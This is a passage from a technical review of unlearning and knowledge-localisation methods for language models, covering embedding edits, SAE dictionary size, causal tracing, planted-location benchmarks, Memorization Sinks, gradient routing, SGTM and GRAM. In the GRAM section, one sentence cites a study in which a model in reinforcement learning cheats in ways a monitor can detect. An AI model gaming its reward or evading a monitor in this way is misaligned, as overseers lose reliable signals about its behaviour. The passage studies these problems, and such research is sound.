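| CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% | 36.9% | 76.6% |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2% | 82.0% | 26.9% | 79.2% |
| RMU | 43.4% | 72.4% | 22.8% | 78.0% |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9% | 80.8% | 22.2% | 81.6% |

Adding EMBER lowers accuracy on the concept in every case and raises it on neighbouring topics. The extra edit reduces collateral damage because Suslik and colleagues tuned each combination separately, so the MLP edit could be gentler when EMBER also edited the embeddings. The benefit depends on the direction of the embedding edit, since adding random noise of matched size to the same embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy on the concept only to 76.9%, compared with 45.8% for EMBER.

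The results differ when the model has to write its own answers. Adding EMBER to CRISP in Gemma-2-2B raised accuracy on the target concept from 2.1% to 10.1%, but also raised accuracy on neighbouring topics from 41.9% to 69.1%. Question format matters even more for PISCES, an earlier method by some of the same researchers that edits MLP weights using SAE features. On eight of the concepts, PISCES cut Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on open questions from 62.0% to 6.5%, but only from 74.2% to 60.5% on multiple choice, so the model could still identify many answers that it no longer gave.

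EMBER also makes the knowledge harder to restore. Suslik and colleagues briefly retrained the edited models on text about each concept that did not contain the test answers. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then reached 76% after CRISP alone, but only 52% after CRISP with EMBER. For RMU, the figures were 70% and 47%. Accuracy was lowest, at 35%, after SNMF with EMBER, although that combination had also lowered the MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4%.

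It is unclear how much of this effect comes from removing knowledge. After SNMF and EMBER had removed Harry Potter from Gemma-2-2B, the model responded to a question about the main character by asking for context, but it could still describe Prince Harry. This selectivity was the goal, but it would also occur if the model still had the facts but could no longer tell what the question was about. The edit covers only English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages. It can also impair the model's handling of some ordinary words. A Llama model edited to forget Valentine's Day got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film.

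### Precision, cost and the need for a dictionary

The precision of an SAE-based edit depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features for every layer of four models. They fine-tuned the models on biographies of invented authors, then damped the features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on that author divided by the rise on the others.

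| Model | Selectivity with 4,000 features | With 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium (345M) | 2.55 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 3.08 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped in all but the smallest model. In GPT-2 Large, they also reduced the overlap between the features active on the target author and on the others. But the test is flawed because it counts reconstruction error as damage on both sets of text. Hatua and colleagues compared the untouched model with one that used the SAE's edited reconstruction, so any reconstruction error pulls the ratio towards 1. A larger dictionary could therefore score better simply because it reconstructs the vectors more accurately. The best layer for the edit followed no pattern across models, so a developer would have to search for it in each model.

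Training a good SAE and labelling its features are also slow and costly, according to Khoriaty and colleagues, so in practice the approach is limited to models that already have public SAEs. Farrell and colleagues, Muhamed and colleagues, CRISP and SSPU all relied at least partly on public SAEs, mostly for small Gemma models. Once an SAE exists, clamping doesn't require training the language model, while CRISP takes about a minute per concept, compared with 11 to 21 seconds for RMU. In tests by Suslik and colleagues, finding good settings took over two hours per concept for CRISP and about one hour for RMU.

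EMBER needs much less compute than an SAE. It finds its features in 7 to 18 seconds and adds about ten minutes to the search for settings. It also works better on embeddings than SAEs do. Suslik and colleagues tried a public Gemma SAE instead and got usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, the SAE found general features about magic and witchcraft, while EMBER found one that grouped Hogwarts, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hermione. SAEs trained directly on the embeddings covered more concepts but still removed much less than EMBER did. An embedding matrix contains only one vector per token, so an SAE has far less to learn from than the millions of activations it normally trains on.

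## Whether localisation finds where knowledge is stored

Methods that edit neurons, directions or sparse features all start by searching for the parts of the model tied to the unwanted content. Even if the edit works, the search may not have found where the model stores that content. In results described earlier, zeroing random neurons had about half of DEPN's effect on phone numbers, and editing random layers removed more toxic continuations than editing the layers picked out by causal tracing. Since 2023, several groups have directly tested whether these searches find where content is stored.

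### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. The method compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

1. In the clean run, record all the internal vectors and the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
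3. Repeat the corrupted run, but put back one clean vector, at one layer and one token position, and let the model continue from there.

The effect of that layer and position is

effect = P(Paris | corrupted, one vector restored) − P(Paris | corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after restoring one vector. The effect of restoring that vector is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position and average the effects over many facts. To study the MLP layers, they restore only those layers' outputs.

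A large effect shows that the restored vector carries enough information to bring back the answer, but not that the weights of that layer supplied the information. A vector restored in the residual stream may contain information that a much earlier layer wrote. Restoring only an MLP layer's output narrows down the source, but the layer could still be passing on information it received.

### Why a successful edit proves little

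In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues noted that researchers often check a localisation by editing the suggested place and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Dai and colleagues, for instance, supported their claim to have found knowledge neurons by suppressing and amplifying them. Hase and colleagues argued that such a check does not establish whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether changing the behaviour requires an edit there, or whether another place would be better. They compared causal tracing with editing directly and found that the layers tracing marks as important do not predict where an edit works best.

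An edit can change a model's answer through a layer that contributed nothing to the original one. Suppose a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" is the sum of contributions from three MLP layers: 4 from layer 5, 1 from layer 10 and 0 from layer 25. The total is 5, so the model answers "Paris", and tracing would mark layer 5 as the most important. An editor can still make layer 25 contribute −6 on this prompt, which brings the total to −1 and changes the answer to "Rome".

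One can reply that tracing and editing serve different purposes. Tracing aims to find which parts of the model carry a fact when it answers, while editing requires knowing where a change in the weights can override that answer. This reply justifies using causal tracing to describe how a model works, but not to choose where to edit.

The reply is also less convincing for unlearning. In the example, layers 5 and 10 still contribute 5 points for "Paris". Anyone who reads the internal vectors before layer 25, or undoes the change at that layer, can recover the fact. So location should matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it.

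In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues compared updating the parameters that attribution methods tie to the target knowledge with updating other parameters. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues interpret this study and the one on editing as showing that success does not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation selects.

One possible explanation is that the knowledge is so widespread, or so easy to override, that the choice of parameters hardly matters. The other is that attribution selects the wrong parameters, in which case nobody has yet tested the right ones. To tell which is right, researchers need a model in which they already know where the knowledge is stored.

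### Planting text in chosen neurons

Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia built such a test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They chose a small share of the neurons in each layer and fine-tuned only those neurons' weights until the model could recite a passage. They then measured each localisation method's recall, which is the share of the chosen neurons that it found. A method that selects 1% of all neurons at random has an expected recall of 1%.

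Their other benchmark uses passages that a model memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows where the model stores these, so the researchers removed the neurons that each method selected and measured how much the model forgot of the target passage and of other memorised passages.

According to the summary of the results in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025), methods borrowed from network pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network, were good at finding neurons that matter for a passage. One of these methods is Hard Concrete, the kind of trainable mask that Chen, Hu and colleagues used to find privacy neurons. However, removing the neurons often affected other memorised passages too, and some of the neurons also play a role in general language tasks. Boglioni and colleagues also report that largely the same neurons were selected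 for different memorised passages.

These methods therefore find neurons that help the model recite a passage, but few that are specific to it. This is consistent with the privacy seesaw, in which zeroing neurons for some phone numbers changed the exposure of thousands of others. The finding also suggests that some of the selected neurons may contribute to reciting memorised text in general.

The planted passages may be easier to find than those learned in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues trained only the chosen neurons and did not mix in ordinary text, which could make the changes in those neurons unusually easy to detect.

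### Fixing the storage place in advance

Boglioni and colleagues chose where a model would store certain data before training it on that data, because they wanted a reference location that did not depend on any attribution method. If they had used one method to define the location, testing another against it would have shown only whether the two agreed.

They continued the pretraining of two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. When a model trained on text about someone, only the weights of that person's group could change. In its simplest form, the update is

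new weight = old weight − learning rate · m · gradient

where m is 1 for the weights assigned to the group and 0 for all others. Ordinary text could change every weight. The assigned weights were scattered over attention and MLP layers. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the details reliably.

The task was then to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three. To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far the change had reversed what the model learned from the personal data. They then used the AUROC, as Suau and colleagues did for toxic neurons, to measure how well the scores separated the weights of the forget groups from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. For each method, they used whichever score gave the best result.

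They tested AlphaEdit and two other methods. MemFlex uses gradients to select the modules where the forget and retain sets differ most, and SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which knows the assigned weights and applies gradient difference only to those. These are the results for email addresses in the 1B model:

| Method | Precision | Correct tokens: people to forget | Correct tokens: people to remember |
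|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% |

No method except OracleGrad was noticeably better than chance at finding the right weights, for any type of data or in either model. A method could still look successful without finding them. In the 7B model, MemFlex reduced the share of correct tokens for forgotten email addresses to 1.6%, the same as OracleGrad, although its precision in finding the right weights was 0.500.

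To test whether precision made the forgetting more durable, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the edited models on other people's details and then tried 200 times to extract the forgotten details. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5.

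But precision was not always necessary. For phone numbers and driving licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, and in the 7B model no phone numbers came back after MemFlex. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because OracleGrad and SimNPO use different losses. A better control would apply gradient difference to the same number of randomly chosen weights, to separate the benefit of changing the right weights from the benefit of changing only a few.

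A method that edits whole neurons, directions or matrices can hardly score well on precision here, because the assigned weights are scattered at random. Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning complete neurons and attention heads, and the models memorised the details about equally well. They chose scattered weights to avoid making assumptions about a model's architecture, but complete neurons would have been a fairer test of a method like DEPN. The results show that these methods can miss knowledge stored in some places, but ordinary training might still gather knowledge where they would find it.

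### Locations that shift during training

Even a correct location can go out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tracked which connections mattered for a task as training went on. The connections run between weight matrices, such as the query matrix of an attention head or the input matrix of an MLP layer. The strength I of a connection is the change in the model's output when the researchers replace the signal it carries with one from another prompt. They measured the shift between two versions of a model by

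circuit distance = Σ | I(before) − I(after) |

If three connections have strengths of 5, 2 and 0 before training and 1, 2 and 4 after, the distance is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. The researchers then scaled the result so that tasks could be compared.

The important connections shifted on every task, even when the model already answered all the training examples correctly. Connections in attention layers generally shifted much more than those in MLP layers, except on a task about gendered pronouns.

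This creates a problem for methods that locate the important components, freeze the rest and then train, because some of the frozen components would have become important during training. Hang Chen and colleagues tested this by updating all components, only the located ones, or the same number chosen at random. The unlearning test targeted hazardous biology from WMDP and, separately, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. Forgetting is 100% minus accuracy on the target, so random guessing on the biology questions gives about 75%.

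| Target | Components updated | Forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated pattern | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Repeated pattern | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Repeated pattern | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that localisation helps in choosing which components to update for knowledge, which depends mainly on MLP layers, but not for skills, which depend mainly on attention. Their results support this only weakly. Choosing components by location instead of at random improved forgetting by 2 points for biology knowledge and 0.3 points for the pattern skill. For the pattern skill, updating fewer components helped more than choosing them by location.

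Localisation helped more when it was done on a model that had already been trained for the task. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the components that had become important, and then used this map to guide training from the original model. Accuracy improved substantially, so a good map can evidently help, but making this one requires doing the training first. Methods based on gradients, including DEPN's attribution score, produced the smallest shifts, probably because gradients also determine where fine-tuning changes the model.

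Outdated maps are less of a problem for DEPN and ProFS, because both edit the model in one go, with no long period of training in which the important components could shift. But if a developer later fine-tunes the edited model, the content may come to depend on components that the edit did not change.

### Where a model looks up a fact

The strongest evidence for localisation comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), who share the doubts about causal tracing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, they argue that causal tracing tends to find the wrong part of the process. When a model answers a question about an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers first retrieve the fact and add it to the internal vector for the athlete's name. Other components then extract the sport from that vector and turn it into an answer.

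Methods that measure only the effect on the output may favour the components that extract facts, because many facts share them. If an edit disrupts only these components, the sport is still present in the internal vectors, and the model may retrieve it by another route when the question is worded differently. In the Paris example, such an edit would override layer 5 in layer 25 instead of changing layer 5 itself.

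Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup layers by training a simple classifier at each layer to read the athlete's sport from the internal vectors. The layers where the classifiers' accuracy rises sharply are the ones that add the information. This works for sports because the dataset has only three possible answers. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they used path patching, which corrupts the signal from one component to another and leaves all other routes intact. They first identified the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

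They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a false answer, such as the wrong sport, updating only the lookup layers. The loss also rewarded correct answers about other facts and good predictions on ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model, all MLP layers, random components, and components chosen by causal tracing or similar methods. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of parameters.

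Edits guided by effects on the output often did no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up best, both when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Using classifiers, the researchers found that the internal vectors had changed to match the new answers, which suggests that the edit did more than block the output. The benefit of editing the lookup layers was clearest for small sets of 16 or 64 athletes. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, for example, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well.

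The comparison includes editing random MLP layers and editing all of them, so the benefit cannot come simply from editing MLP layers. Location can therefore matter, provided the layers are chosen because they look up the fact and not for their effect on the answer. But finding the lookup layers took manual analysis. The result also concerns whole layers, so it supports choosing MLP layers carefully, as LAW's predecessors tried to do, more than it supports DEPN's selection of single neurons.

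### Localising a whole field of knowledge

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, applied localisation to broader targets: hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their method, LOCUS (Localized Orthogonal Capability Unlearning through Subspaces), pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic. It then swaps the internal vectors of the two questions at one module at a time. Write s for the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its average score for the other answers. The effect of a module is

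effect = [s(hazardous) − s(hazardous, with harmless vector)] + β · [s(harmless, with hazardous vector) − s(harmless)]

The first bracket is large if the model needs the module's vector to answer the hazardous question. The second is large if that vector is enough to make the capability appear on a harmless question. The constant β weights the second bracket. If the score for the hazardous question falls from 6 to 2, the score for the harmless question rises from 1 to 2, and β is 1, the effect is 4 + 1 = 5.

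LOCUS searches whole layers first, then the attention and MLP blocks in the most important layers, then the matrices inside those blocks. Within these matrices, it selects the weights whose value times gradient is largest. It then projects out directions specific to the hazardous questions, sparing those that other tasks use. Finally, it trains the selected weights to weaken the hazardous knowledge that remains, again avoiding changes that would harm performance on other tasks.

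In Qwen3-8B, LOCUS reduced average accuracy on the hazardous questions from 62.1% to 38.9%, and ordinary gradient ascent reduced it to 39.8%. Both accuracies are still well above chance. LOCUS preserved 95.8% of the model's general performance, while gradient ascent preserved only 87.4%.

The capability was concentrated in some modules but not confined to one place. The top fifth of the modules accounted for 58% of the total effect in Qwen3-8B, 51% in Gemma-3-4B and 47% in Phi-4-mini. In Qwen3-8B, allowing LOCUS to change 1% of the weights reduced accuracy to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of general performance. Raising the limit to 5% reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 38.8%, but preserved only 91.8% of general performance.

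Das and Roy also compared the located modules with random sets of the same size. For small and medium-sized sets, editing the located modules generally removed much more of the capability. The difference shrank as the sets grew, since a large random set is likely to include important modules. Repeated searches selected similar modules, with an average overlap between 65% and 74% depending on the model. The overlap is the number of modules that two searches share, divided by the number that at least one of them selected.

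Dropping localisation from LOCUS worsened the balance between forgetting and general performance more than dropping any other stage, in all three models. This is good evidence that localisation helps LOCUS. However, a version that used projection alone, with neither localisation nor the final training, did better than the version that dropped only localisation. The final training may therefore do harm when it isn't confined to selected weights. Part of the benefit of localisation could come from limiting this harm rather than from finding the hazardous knowledge.

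### Traces in attention and gate matrices

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, looked beyond the MLP layers, searching for traces of knowledge in every weight matrix except the embeddings. They borrow the word "engram" from neuroscience, where it means the physical trace of a memory. For a matrix W, they calculate

W⁺ = W Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

and subtract a multiple of W⁺ from W. Here Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the counterparts of LAW's matrix C, calculated from the inputs to W on the forget set and the retain set. Where the sum has no inverse, the method uses its closest equivalent.

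If W has two input coordinates, with Σ⁺ = diag(1, 9) and Σ⁻ = diag(99, 1), the retain set mostly uses the first coordinate and the forget set mostly uses the second. W⁺ then contains 1/100 of the first column of W and 9/10 of the second, so subtracting W⁺ from W leaves 99% of the first column and 10% of the second. Like LAW, the method mostly preserves the directions that other text uses.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about invented authors and then removed a tenth of the data. The traces were largest, relative to the original weights, in the query and key matrices of the attention layers and in the gate matrices of the MLP layers. Query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens an attention head reads from. Gate matrices help determine which MLP neurons become active.

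The team then edited different groups of matrices. The overall score below combines forgetting, general ability and resistance to attacks meant to detect whether the model was trained on the data. Remaining memorisation is 1 for the unedited model and 0 for a model that never saw the data.

| Matrices edited | Overall score | General ability | Remaining memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.926 | 0.028 |
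| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.554 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.076 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.968 | 0.505 |

Editing only the query, key and gate matrices works as well overall as editing everything. Editing only the other matrices still removed about half of the memorisation, so Kwon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the knowledge resides in the query, key and gate matrices and that editing the others completely fails to remove it. The comparison also favours the query, key and gate matrices, because the method makes its strongest changes where it finds the largest traces and therefore edited the remaining matrices more weakly.

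Query, key and gate matrices control which information the model reads and which neurons it activates, so another possible interpretation of the result is that changing them stops the model from reaching the facts without deleting them from the other matrices. Kwon and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their method identifies a part of the trained model with a certain function and does not reconstruct what training changed.

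They also tried applying the formula only to the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights, which seem the natural place to look for facts learned in fine-tuning. The overall score fell to 0.446. They attribute the drop to errors that build up from layer to layer, because they could no longer treat each layer separately in this version of the problem. Knowing which weights fine-tuning had changed was not enough to remove the facts with this formula.

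### Can the findings be reconciled?

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "stored" in different ways. In LACUNA, it refers to the weights that training changed. DEPN, causal tracing and LOCUS look for the components that matter when the model produces an answer. The two can differ, because a fact written into one set of weights may depend on many others to affect the output. A search can therefore correctly identify important components and still miss the weights that training changed.

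Whether location matters also depends on how researchers measure success. Many changes can stop a model from giving an answer, so researchers who check only the answer tend to find that location hardly matters. MemFlex, for instance, suppressed email addresses without editing the right weights. Location tends to matter more when researchers ask in another format or retrain the model, as in the tests on athletes and on LACUNA's email addresses. The phone numbers in LACUNA are an exception.

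Differences in set size may explain some of the conflict over random controls. Hang Chen and colleagues updated 800 components, about a fifth of the total, and found little difference between located and random ones on arithmetic. Das and Roy found the clearest differences for small sets. These results are compatible, because a random fifth of a model will probably contain many useful components.

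The conflict between LOCUS and the results of Guo and colleagues is harder to resolve. Guo and colleagues found that choosing components by their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole model. LOCUS also chooses modules this way, yet localisation seems to be its most useful stage. LOCUS may benefit from comparing hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic, which should exclude components that help to produce any answer. Targeting whole fields of knowledge rather than individual facts may also help. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same task, so these explanations remain guesses.

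None of these studies tested DEPN, ProFS or LAW as published. AlphaEdit is closely related to LAW, so its poor result in LACUNA is a reason for caution about LAW, though a weaker one than it looks because of the scattered weights. The evidence supports the claim that DEPN's neurons influence the private text, but not that they contain it. The studies are least relevant to ProFS, because they deal with facts, personal details and skills rather than a style of speech. ProFS also edits every MLP layer from the middle of the model upwards, so it depends less on finding an exact place than on finding the right directions.

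## Training a model so that knowledge is stored in a known place

Developers can choose where a model will store something before they train it, instead of searching for the place afterward. LACUNA did this to get a reference location for testing other methods. Several groups have used the same step for unlearning. They train a model so that certain content collects in chosen neurons, then ablate those neurons.

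### Neurons tied to single examples

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had a random wrong label. Nothing in such an image indicates its label, so a network can reproduce the label only by memorising it. In a normally trained network, removing about 5 neurons was enough to change the answer for a memorised image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. But these neurons were scattered over many layers.

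Their method, example-tied dropout, fixes the location in advance. Some neurons in each layer are active for every image. Each image also has a small set of additional neurons that are active only when the network trains on that image. The always-active neurons learn what many images have in common, and the additional ones can learn what is specific to a single image. After training, the researchers switch off all the additional neurons. In the results below, accuracy on mislabelled images is how often the network gives the wrong label it was trained on.

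| Dataset | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with ordinary random dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels, so the method's success in removing them depends on tying neurons to examples. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network could no longer classify after the removal were ambiguous or unusual. The method removes whatever the network learned from one example alone, useful or not, so a language model treated this way might lose rare facts along with private strings.

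### Why memorised text is hard to cut out afterwards

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, applied the idea to language models. They first tested whether special training is necessary. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. They then searched for the neurons responsible for memorizing the repeated stories, using trainable masks and a gradient attribution score similar to DEPN's.

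Dropping the neurons found by attribution removed the random strings with little damage to the model, but was less effective at removing ordinary stories. Both search methods did more damage when removing ordinary text. This suggests that a phone number would be easier to remove than a passage from a novel.

Ghosal and colleagues explain that a model memorises natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general. They prove that training favours this overlap in a simplified linear network, where gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest weights. For example, storing a change of size 4 in one new direction adds 4² = 16 to the sum of squared weights. Spreading the change over four existing directions, with 1 in each, adds only about 4 if the existing weights are small. The proof needs strong assumptions, so it makes the overlap plausible in real models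 but does not establish it.

### Memorization Sinks

To fix this, Ghosal and colleagues tried letting repeated text update only a set of memorisation neurons, and all other text update only the general neurons. The model became worse at predicting new text, because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on. Those neurons had stayed active on all text, so the general neurons had come to depend on their output.

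Memorization Sinks avoids both problems. In the main small-scale test, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared and always active, and the other 30% form a pool. Each document has an ID that determines which random 30% of the pool is switched on. With a pool of 1,000 neurons, each document would use 300, and two documents would have about 90 in common. In larger experiments, the ID is a hash, a number computed from the document's text, so every copy of a document activates the same neurons.

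The method relies on the model partly forgetting a repeated text while it trains on other texts, which change the same weights. All of these other texts can overwrite what a shared neuron has learned, but only about 30% of them affect a given pool neuron, so the pool neurons retain more of the repeated text. When that text appears again, the model already predicts it fairly well, which leaves the shared neurons less to memorise. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on the pool neurons, because the set of active pool neurons keeps changing.

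With the pool removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. Ordinary training brings the loss on repeated stories close to zero, but this model's loss on them was about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text mixed with repeated stories. Removing the pool from these models closed at least half of the gap between their loss on repeated stories and their loss on new ones. They predicted new stories at least as well as models trained on each story only once, so the method kept the benefit of repetition, which filtering out duplicates loses.

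However, much memorisation remains, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could still extract the stories. The method also needs consistent IDs. It worked when 10% of repetitions had a wrong ID, but much less well when 50% did. Hashing could therefore make the method less effective on real web data, because copies that differ by one word would normally get unrelated IDs.

### Gradient routing

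Memorization Sinks separates what is specific to one text from what many texts share, so nobody has to label the unwanted content. Removing a chosen topic requires labels, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses to control which parts of a model learn from which data. The model processes every text as usual. When training works backwards to calculate the weight changes, a mask multiplies the gradient passing through chosen components, usually by 1 or 0. A 0 blocks the gradient, so the weights behind that component learn nothing through that path.

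In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to make it unlearn those that mention forests or trees, a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers. On selected tokens in the forest stories, they slowed or reversed learning in the original neurons, so that the extra ones did most of the learning. Then they deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

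When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering them out was more robust than gradient routing to retraining on 64 of them. When some had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to what they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in the chosen neurons. Those neurons also help to predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error on it, so training pushes the rest of the model less strongly to learn the same features. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. The output tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate then included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

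A test on a model with 700 million parameters was less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these neurons raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology texts (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. The remaining effect was selective but small, with perplexity about 20% above its original level on biology and 3% above it on web text.

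### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the technique. Their method, SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking), reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every block for the unwanted topic and treats the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them.
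- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

The second rule should prevent the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues observed. SGTM also masks the weight changes, whereas the earlier version masked gradients as they passed through the network. The earlier version distorted learning in other parts of the model and still let some unwanted text change the general weights.

To measure how much gets past the masks, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After ablation, the model knew about as much Spanish as a normal model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering would have a leakage of 100% by definition, because the unlabelled text would stay in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew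 from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the model's English was noticeably worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

In the main test, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It also retained more of the related subjects than the strictly filtered model did. SGTM needed 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

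The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM's result may partly reflect its somewhat weaker general performance. Shilov and colleagues also stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that its general performance matched SGTM's, and the two models relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages. All these models are too small for tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so the experiments measured how well they predict text rather than what they could help someone do.

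### A removable module for each topic

Even with perfect labels, filtering the training data gives only one model per training run, and a company may want to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers and withhold it from the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which adds a small extra MLP for each sensitive topic beside every main MLP. Text on a topic always trains that topic's module and, in the main experiment, changes the rest of the model only half the time. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models, depending on which modules the developer switches on.

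Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured performance by a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training a normal model needs to reach the same loss / the normal model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology papers as well as a normal model does after 60% of its training. The ratio stays well above zero even for a topic the model has never seen, because the model learns much of the language in those papers from general text.

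With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. With half the labels missing, the ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, which again suggests absorption. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that routing only the cheating a monitor could detect also kept a model from learning other ways to cheat.

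Roland and colleagues also built separate modules without gradient routing. They trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and trained a small adapter for each topic. This worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete, but no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. The adapters also interfered with one another when several were on.

GRAM and the filtered models also resisted retraining about equally well, although the test used only about half a million tokens per topic. With both methods, the gap behind a normal model on the removed topics widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they don't know whether later instruction tuning would weaken the separation. Developers have to choose the topics before training, so GRAM can't help with a danger nobody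 foresaw or a later deletion request.

### Moving knowledge in a trained model

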